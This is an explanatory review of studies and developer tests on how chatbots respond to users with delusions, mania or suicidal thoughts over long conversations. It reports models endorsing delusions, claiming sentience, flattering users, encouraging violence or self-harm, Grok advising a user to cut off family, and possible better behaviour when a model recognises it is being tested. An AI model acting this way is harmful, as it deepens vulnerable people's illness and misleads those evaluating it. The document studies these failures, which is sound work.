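In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded each reply separately, which let them track how risk rose and fell within a conversation. Their test, SIM-VAIL, appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and later in *Nature Medicine*. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most 10 turns. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

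On average, concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn, and faster with users in mania or psychosis. But the average combines four patterns. Some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, some got steadily worse, and some became risky just after the first turn and stayed that way. In the rest, risk rose and then fell again. A test that stops at the first breach would have counted many of these recoveries as failures.

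Among the chatbots tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the users, so in its own tests it was talking to a copy of itself, and a closely related model judged the conversations. When GPT-5.2 graded the same conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the first judge's, so bias in the first judge is unlikely to explain the ranking. This check can't show whether users simulated by Claude are easier for Claude to handle.

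The simulated user could end a conversation early once it had drawn out the failure it was testing for, and the median conversation lasted eight turns. Some of the worst conversations may therefore be missing from turns 9 and 10, which would make the rise in risk look smaller than it was.

The paper attributes the rise to ordinary supportive habits, which can worsen a particular illness. Reassurance calms a person with obsessive fears for a few minutes, and then they ask again. Enthusiasm for someone's plans is usually kind, but a person in mania may respond by sleeping even less. The feedback loop between user and model described earlier takes a different form in each condition.

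### When distress comes with a delusion

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, an early test of how models respond to delusions. In each of its 16 scenarios, a delusion builds over 12 turns. The user starts to voice delusional ideas in turns 4–6, and by turns 7–9 holds them more firmly and shuts out other people's views. Eight models went through every scenario, producing 1,536 replies. A judge model scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm and whether it directed the user towards help. The models differed markedly, but each scenario compresses into 12 turns a process that took three weeks for Allan Brooks.

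*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same three scores to 4,200 conversations of 16 turns and added a control. Each of the 30 simulated people had two versions. In one, the person became more and more distressed, and in the last four turns disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to hurt others. In the other, the distress took the same course, but the person also held a delusion, for example that the AI was a god. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, played all the users.

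GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Of the four open-weight models tested, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41% and the three smaller ones in 53–61%. The delusion also changed how the models responded to danger. In the last four turns, OLMo 3 7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of conversations with distress alone, but in 22% of those with a delusion. For Qwen3 30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. But GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more often when there was a delusion.

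The weaker models could recognise distress and still not act on it. When the researchers had them rate the distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the late turns, with or without a delusion. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported a similar gap in October from research shared with *TIME*, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help.

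Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from what they call "narrative debt". Each time a model accepts a delusional premise, a later objection fits the conversation less well. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), while in conversations with distress alone they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). This fits the evidence that models continue patterns from their own earlier replies, but a correlation can't establish that accepting premises makes a model intervene less. A model that is bad at noticing delusions would both accept more premises and intervene less, even if neither caused the other.

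The study also cannot show the effect of conversation length. The pace at which distress grew made no detectable difference, but every conversation was 16 turns long and the disclosure of harm always came in turns 13–16, so there was no comparison with the same disclosure made early, such as at turn 2.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked the language of the simulated users instead of the chatbot's. The users' delusion-related language increased as they talked with GPT-5 and two small open-weight models. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the user sounded. So a chatbot's replies can change the course of a simulated conversation. This doesn't show whether they would change a real person's conviction, since a simulated user has no beliefs and doesn't get tired.

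### Models that became more careful

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, April 2026) provides the best evidence on whether decline is inevitable. In September 2025, a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who felt detached from reality, spent 116 turns with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5 Instant. Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. ChatGPT went along with this belief, took the name "Anima", claimed to be developing consciousness and helped him keep a log of evidence. By the end, Lee thought he could edit reality.

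In December 2025 the researchers gave five models this transcript as if it were their own earlier conversation, followed by one of 12 new messages from Lee. In one message he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication. In others he proposed cutting off his family or hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model answered every message under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Any consistent change in the answers would be drift. The method is close to a replay test, except that the user was acting.

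Human coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on eight behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. Four of the behaviours were risky, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and four were protective, such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Effect of more earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
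| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's behaviour worsened most clearly. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. In a fresh chat it told the user that it had no emotions or consciousness, but after the full transcript it called itself "an emergent mind". It still showed some caution, though to little effect. When Lee wanted to stop his medication, GPT-4o advised him to consult the prescriber, then agreed that the drugs were dulling his view of the simulation and offered to help him record what he perceived without them.

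Grok hardly changed because it was already unsafe at the start. When a user proposed leaving their family for "the mission", Grok told them in its first reply to block their family's texts, change phone numbers and move if necessary. A test limited to the first message would have shown that Grok was unsafe, but would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it later became.

The same 116 turns made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more protective. They often used the relationship with Lee to help him, and took responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged him, which they had not written, so that a change of course wouldn't feel like a betrayal. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused to present the simulation as true and drafted a letter saying that his thoughts had become overwhelming and he needed support. In an interview for 404 Media's *Researchers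 Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls called this progress evidence that better protection is technically feasible, and a reason to hold developers to it.

A long history pushes a model to continue the story, but it also provides evidence about the user. A single message about a sinister reflection in a mirror could come from someone writing a horror story. A hundred messages about isolation and a simulated world are much stronger evidence that the writer is ill. Nicholls and colleagues similarly describe the safer models as evaluating the earlier conversation as evidence, and the others as adopting its worldview.

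The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because Lee's beliefs also became more extreme between turn 50 and turn 116, and no model answered the same messages after 116 turns of ordinary conversation. The result therefore applies to a long delusional history, and an ordinary conversation of the same length might have had no effect. The transcript was also artificial for the two safer models, which would probably have objected much earlier if they had been talking to Lee themselves. They showed that they could recover from a bad conversation written by another model, but it is less certain that they could recover from one they had drifted into on their own.

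The samples were also small, as each model answered each message only once at each length. The coders could tell how much conversation had come before. The researchers generated five more answers in each of two cases. Claude's were the same in substance, and Grok affirmed suicidal thoughts in four of its five and hedged in the other. The gap between the two groups of models is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the smaller changes within a model are less certain.

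### The timing of help

Two other studies also found that models' behaviour can change in opposite directions over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton audit, used the language model Kimi K2 to play users with conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudoscientific discoveries. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred these users to outside help about equally often over 20 turns. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. The average for the whole conversation does not show this difference, which matters because a user who is getting worse needs the later referrals most.

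Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested conversations longer than 20 turns. In November and December 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The user first mentions stress and asks about online tracking, then gradually comes to believe that technology is being used against him. Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from taking the messages at face value to consistently treating them as signs of a mental health problem.

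| First reply that raised a possible mental health problem | Models |
|---|---|
| Days 3–6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Days 7–14 | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Days 21–26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The user's messages grew steadily more alarming, and the warning signs were much easier to see by day 21. The late change in the third group therefore does not necessarily mean that those models improved as the conversation got longer. The last group is more telling, because its models explained less and offered more emotional support as the user deteriorated, and never suggested that he might be unwell. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

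Both GPT-5.1 models eventually settled on a clinical view of the problem, but neither ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot, although it had become part of his delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, when he had reported only a bad night's sleep and thoughts of being watched. Sterna and colleagues count advice this early as a failure too, because a person with a passing worry may need reassurance and an ordinary explanation before a referral. Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days could change on a second run, but a difference as large as day 6 versus never is less likely to be due to chance.

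In a shorter test, reported in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent 14 scripts of 10 messages each to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, running every script five times per model. A judge model scored all 2,100 replies. Average empathy was the same across the three, but GPT-5-mini detected crises better than GPT-4o (9.20 against 8.41 out of 10) and was somewhat more willing to give risky advice. The models differed most at moments of crisis partway through the conversations. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis dropped to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-4o failed there because of what the child had disclosed, after only a few turns.

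### Testing the product people use

Most of these teams tested the models through an API, a connection that lets a program send messages directly to a model. The public uses an app, which can add its own instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two in 56 conversations, with student assistants copying the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the app. Its score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high, and it referred users to help one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API, though the difference was smaller. API tests can therefore overstate or understate how harmful a model's behaviour is in the app. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately, but the main results held whether the scores came from any one of them or from the judge model.

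Results can also go out of date without any announcement. In an August 2025 test, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. In October, Kirgis and colleagues sent the same opening prompts to the model under the same name and found roughly the reverse.

The audit also showed a limit of simulated users. One agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing as it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. GPT-5 replied encouragingly throughout. A real person would have stopped typing at some point, leaving a gap of hours in the conversation.

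Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has come closest to testing at the scale of real use. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the labs also scanned a week of user chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

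Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis. They did worse when the danger appeared within another task, such as a story or role play about suicide. Fried and Mills report that most would help write a farewell note even when the user was clearly distressed. But the conversations were short, averaging about 20 messages, or 10 turns, based on a little over a million messages across 50,000 conversations.

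### Whether decline is general

Whether an assistant gets worse as a conversation grows longer depends on the model. The same transcript made GPT-4o worse and GPT-5.2 better, so decline is not an unavoidable effect of a long context. The developer alone doesn't explain the difference either, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI, and in the 30-message test Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised a problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised on day 6. The change probably comes from how developers trained the newer models, though none of these studies could examine the training.

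The average rise in SIM-VAIL is compatible with this, because it combines results from nine chatbots of different ages, and the simulated users become harder to answer. GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026, is also prominent in the evidence for decline. But the problem also affects newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro was a month old when its risk score rose with Lee's transcript.

Even if a model never gets worse, exposure still accumulates over a long conversation, and the tests provide little evidence about this because so few of them are long.

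| Study | Most turns | User's messages came from | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Keeman and Keeman | 10 | A fixed script | A judge model |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 12 | Set scenarios | A judge model |
| Aquilina and colleagues | 16 | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-30B |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 20 | Kimi K2 | Students and GPT-5 |
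| Sterna and colleagues | 30 | A fixed script | Psychology students |
| Nicholls and colleagues | 116 | A researcher playing Lee | Human coders |

Only two of the eight studies in the table go past 20 turns. One used a fixed script and the other a finished transcript, so in neither could the user react to the model under test. The feedback loop between user and model therefore remains almost untested at the lengths where the worst cases occurred.

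At the average pace of Brooks's three-week conversation, 20 turns would take about 70 minutes and 116 turns about seven hours. The models that grew more careful with Lee might stay careful for three weeks, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. When it replayed real users' chats, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

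## What real transcripts and developers' own tests show

Real conversations avoid some of the weaknesses of simulated ones, because real users get tired, go to bed, come back the next day and sometimes continue for thousands of messages. But researchers usually get these transcripts from people who came to harm, so they are a poor guide to long conversations in general. Developers can study all their users' conversations, but most of what they publish is scores from tests they designed themselves.

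### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o.

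The messages came from 4,761 conversations. Even though these people came to harm, their median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven turns. A few very long conversations raised the mean to 82 messages. Ten of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Tests of 10 to 20 turns are therefore similar in length to most of these people's conversations, but far shorter than the extreme ones.

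People's longest conversations usually came in the first half of their history rather than at the end of a slow build-up. This was true for 12 of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, and for four of them the longest came within the first 6%. Some of the histories may be incomplete, so this is only a rough guide.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash checked the messages for 28 behaviours. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, claims or hints of sentience in 21% of them, and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Many of these percentages are probably too high. In a random sample of 280 checks, Gemini marked the behaviour as present 49 times, and most human raters agreed that it was present only 25 times. Its labels for romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more accurate than most of the others.

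Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Within three messages of a suicidal statement, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. After violent statements, it encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in a sixth. Only three people sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The percentages therefore describe a few people's conversations and can't be used to estimate how often chatbots in general respond this way.

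### Romance and the length of a conversation

Moore and colleagues also looked for behaviours that went with longer conversations. They used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. For each behaviour, they fitted this equation to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the behaviour is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

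Position is the fraction of the conversation already over, so a message halfway through has a position of 0.5. The important number is β₁. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of how much conversation remained after messages with the behaviour to how much remained after messages without it. If the ratio is 2 and 50 messages typically remained after an ordinary message at the halfway point, 100 typically remained after one with the behaviour.

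The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic statement, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. The effect was smaller when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, after which the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

The regression can't show whether relational themes such as romance kept people talking or resulted from heavy use. The paper's conclusion states that these themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but its abstract is more cautious and allows for either explanation.

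Part of the problem is that the equation measures a message's position as a fraction of the conversation's length. The number of messages remaining equals the total length multiplied by (1 − position), so comparing messages at the same position amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. Suppose a 1,000-message conversation turns romantic only at message 900, and a 100-message conversation never does. The romantic messages still have ten times as many messages after them as those at the same position in the short conversation, even though romance can't have caused the first 900 messages.

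Romantic statements were more common in long conversations. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, but a long conversation also gives romance more time to develop, and a lonely person may be inclined to both. The equation doesn't adjust for differences between people. One person supplied 31% of all the messages, and the longest conversation has as much weight as about 360 conversations of median length.

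Another result fits a feedback loop a little better. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But the baseline is the average over all the histories, including those with little or no romance. Romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, so some of the increase would appear even if the user's latest message had no effect on the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot's replies just before and just after the user's first romantic statement would be more informative.

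The data also include only people who reported harm, so they leave out anyone who had equally long and romantic conversations and was fine. The histories can therefore show what happened in conversations that went wrong, but not how often long or romantic conversations go wrong.

### Replaying the conversations with newer models

In August 2026, Moore and a largely overlapping team turned part of the same collection into a replay test called DelusionEval. It contains 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, taken from 18 people's real conversations. At every user message, the model being tested receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. GPT-5.1 reads the reply with the messages before it and grades it for one of 16 behaviours. The test then discards the reply and moves on to the next user message, again with the original conversation as context, so the user never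 reacts to the model being tested.

This table gives the share of replies showing four of the behaviours. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Replies by | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
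| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 11% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

For each behaviour, the researchers deliberately chose stretches in which the original chatbot had shown it often, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. A model may also reasonably discourage self-harm in one reply and not repeat itself in the next, so GPT-5.4's 70% in the last column doesn't mean that the other 30% of its replies were dangerous. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, and no reply in the test gave help with self-harm.

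Newer models were not always better than older ones. Across the four behaviours classed as delusional in the test, GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 32%, the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 50%, and GPT-5.4 16%. A low rate of bad behaviour didn't guarantee good behaviour. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy rate of any model tested, at 10%, but discouraged harm in only 5% of replies.

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was 2.6 points lower with high reasoning, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the suspicion that reasoning helps less in emotional conversations than with arithmetic. Qwen often treated a conversation as fiction or role play when the user was sincere, which may help explain why. In one case, the larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning text that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific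 sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

#### The effect of a longer history

Moore then gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation from before each stretch. With more history, the model showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often.

A longer history contains more bad replies that GPT-5.4 might have copied from the original chatbot, so the researchers used a regression to control for how often that chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in romantic or friendly attachment and 4 points in delusional behaviour, and a fall of about 4 points in discouraging harm. There was no detectable effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

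In line with this, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% over 350 extra messages, or about 3 points per 100. The 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's result in the main test. But the self-harm conversations came from only six people. Also, only stretches that began at least 350 messages into a conversation could be tested with that much history, while the comparison without extra history included earlier stretches too. The later stretches may have been harder to begin with, so the paper includes companion plots on a uniform sample.

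The 4-point rise in delusional behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean more endorsement of delusions. For GPT-5.4, this category consisted mostly of talk about awakening, consciousness and similar themes, which appeared in 41% of replies in the stretches chosen for it. The rise could reflect more of that talk.

GPT-5.4's decline seems to conflict with the experiment in which GPT-5.2 became more protective after 116 turns with "Lee". One possible reason is that Lee's transcript followed a single delusion that grew steadily more obvious, whereas real histories move between topics, and a warning sign may have come up only once, hundreds of messages earlier. Another is that Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, while DelusionEval's shortest condition already included up to 20 messages. GPT-5.4 may have picked up the obvious warning signs from those 20 and gained little from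 the rest. Running both models on both sets of conversations would help to settle this.

Like the experiment with Lee, DelusionEval doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations and so added delusional content as well as text.

#### Why GPT-4o looked safer the second time

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers ran it again. Its rate of delusional behaviour was 50%, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, and its rate of sycophancy was 36%, compared with 62%.

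Moore expected a difference because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original replies were bad. A model might give a bad reply to some message half the time by chance. If a test includes only those bad replies, the original failure rate is 100%, but a rerun will fail about half the time even though the model hasn't improved.

The results for good behaviour support this explanation. The researchers chose some stretches because the original chatbot had discouraged violence in them. In these stretches, the rerun GPT-4o discouraged violence in 7% of replies, compared with 19% for the original chatbots. If GPT-4o had really become safer, the rate should have gone up. The rate of discouraging self-harm was almost unchanged, at 30% compared with 28%.

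Selection may not explain the whole difference. The replay left out ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of other chats and everything before the 20-message stretch. It also used only the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI changed the model several times. About a third of the original replies came from GPT-5 or from models the researchers couldn't identify. If the missing system prompt or memory made the original replies worse, DelusionEval underestimates how badly newer models would behave in a real app.

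Comparing a new model with the original transcripts therefore exaggerates its progress. The GPT-4o rerun is a fairer baseline because it used the same test and conditions. GPT-5.4 still improved a great deal on that baseline, with delusional behaviour down from 50% to 16% and discouragement of harm up from 22% to 63%.

### OpenAI's tests

Two months after admitting that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The paper describes a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It also published a curve showing that when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October version of GPT-5 was safer than before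 and its safety held up better as the conversation grew.

The curve supports the earlier admission, since it implies that safety declined more as conversations grew longer before the update. But it covers only one kind of request, and refusing to describe a suicide method is easier to define and train than noticing that someone is losing touch with reality.

The 95% claim is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say what the percentage refers to. If 95% of whole conversations contained no bad reply, that would be a strong result for such difficult cases. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply would be 64% after 20 replies and over 99% after 100.

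The same update also raised the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards on other tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The share rose from 27% to 92% for mental health problems such as psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The improvement on mental health problems is consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues observed from outside OpenAI: GPT-5's behaviour towards deluded users roughly reversed between August and October 2025.

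A language model graded these tests against OpenAI's guidelines, so a score of 92% measures agreement with OpenAI's definition of a good reply. A fair number of clinicians might define it differently, since those who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

#### Simulated users who adapt

OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The simulated users are realistic but try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on two models released in ChatGPT that August, includes scores going back to GPT-5.3 Instant. Each score is the share of replies that did not violate OpenAI's safety policies.

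| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The self-harm score rose by 15 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and the June update, then fell by almost 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the fall was statistically significant, but it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It planned to investigate why the two results differed.

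A fall from 96.7% to 90.1% means bad replies became three times as common, rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a ten-reply conversation would rise from 29% to 65%. These are deliberately hard cases, so the figures don't apply to ordinary users.

OpenAI's older self-harm test, which uses fixed conversations, showed almost none of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on it and its predecessor 93.7%. Fixed conversations alone would have given the company no warning, which is good evidence for testing with users who can react. But OpenAI gives one average for all replies and does not state how long the conversations were, so the scores don't show whether failures are spread evenly through a conversation or concentrated near the end.

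By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). These conversations are closer to real crises than a request for a suicide method is, since many people at risk never state their intent outright. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

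OpenAI has also kept the adaptive simulated users, which appear in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) alongside a separate test called MentalHealthBench.

A model may behave better in any of these tests if it recognises that it is in one. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects rules and permissions, and a model could also notice that a person in crisis is simulated. Replays of real conversations reduce the problem but don't remove it. In DelusionEval, for example, the privacy software sometimes replaced a name with a full name and professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat.

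### Anthropic's tests

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from several kinds of test. The first three rows below concern suicide and self-harm, and the last concerns sycophancy. All the scores are for models that Anthropic has since replaced.

| Appropriate replies | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
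| Multi-turn conversations | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
| Replay of real conversations | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |
| Replay, sycophancy | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | – |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score only 1.4 points apart on safety in single-message tests, but 30 points apart in multi-turn conversations. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed most of the problem in Opus 4.1 and most of the improvement in Opus 4.5.

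Much of the drop in multi-turn scores could come from longer conversations giving a model more chances to fail, so the lower scores don't prove that the models got worse as conversations went on. If a conversation had ten replies, and each failed as often as a reply to a single message, Opus 4.5 would get through 87% of conversations without a failure, close to its actual 86%. For Opus 4.1, the same calculation gives 75%, well above its actual 56%, so something else probably contributed. But ten replies is an assumption, and the multi-turn test was also stricter. It checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much.

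For the replays, Anthropic used real conversations that people had shared through the app's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, sometimes badly, and the newer model had to continue as if it had written them. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. So a newer model can usually respond well even after poor earlier replies, which is consistent with how Opus 4.5 treated Lee.

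The models did much worse on sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of the replays, and Haiku 4.5, the best of the three models tested, did so in 37%. The rates may be low partly because Anthropic did not specifically choose conversations with inappropriate replies for this test, so some may have had little to correct. But the company still saw significant room for improvement in all three models.

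Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. DelusionEval offers some outside support for this account. Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest in 11% of its replies in that test, compared with 31% for the newer, larger Opus 4.7, although the two models endorsed delusions equally often.

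Opus 4.5 was poor at correcting a conversation that was already sycophantic, but it did well at keeping a new one from becoming sycophantic. In another test, one Claude model played a user for dozens of exchanges and another model graded the conversation. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

This difference matters for someone like Allan Brooks. A message about suicide gives a model a clear reason to change its tone, and Opus 4.5 usually did so. Brooks sent no such message on his first evening. He described a theory about numbers, and the chatbot praised it. A model that picks up such a conversation, through a long thread or a memory of earlier chats, may keep praising the person's ideas until the danger is obvious, and by then the person may have believed the praise for weeks.

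## What happens to the user during and after long sessions

A long conversation can change how a person feels while talking, how they sleep and behave in the hours afterwards, and how they are doing weeks later. It can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose someone who can't sleep after a breakup talks to a chatbot from one in the morning until four and feels calmer. The next day they are exhausted, cancel dinner with a friend and look forward to talking again that night. After a month of this they may be lonelier than before, even though every conversation calmed them at the time.

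A rating at the end of a chat is a poor guide to how the person will be that night or a month later. This is partly because relief encourages people to come back whether or not the problem has changed, which takes time away from sleep and other people. A conversation may also feel awful and still do a lot of good, for example if a chatbot persuades someone to tell their sister about suicidal thoughts.

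Researchers have collected plenty of these ratings, and several teams have followed people for weeks, but there is much less evidence about the hours in between.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose.

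People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. Adjusted for starting scores, the coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1–4), −0.05 for socialising (0–5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1–5).

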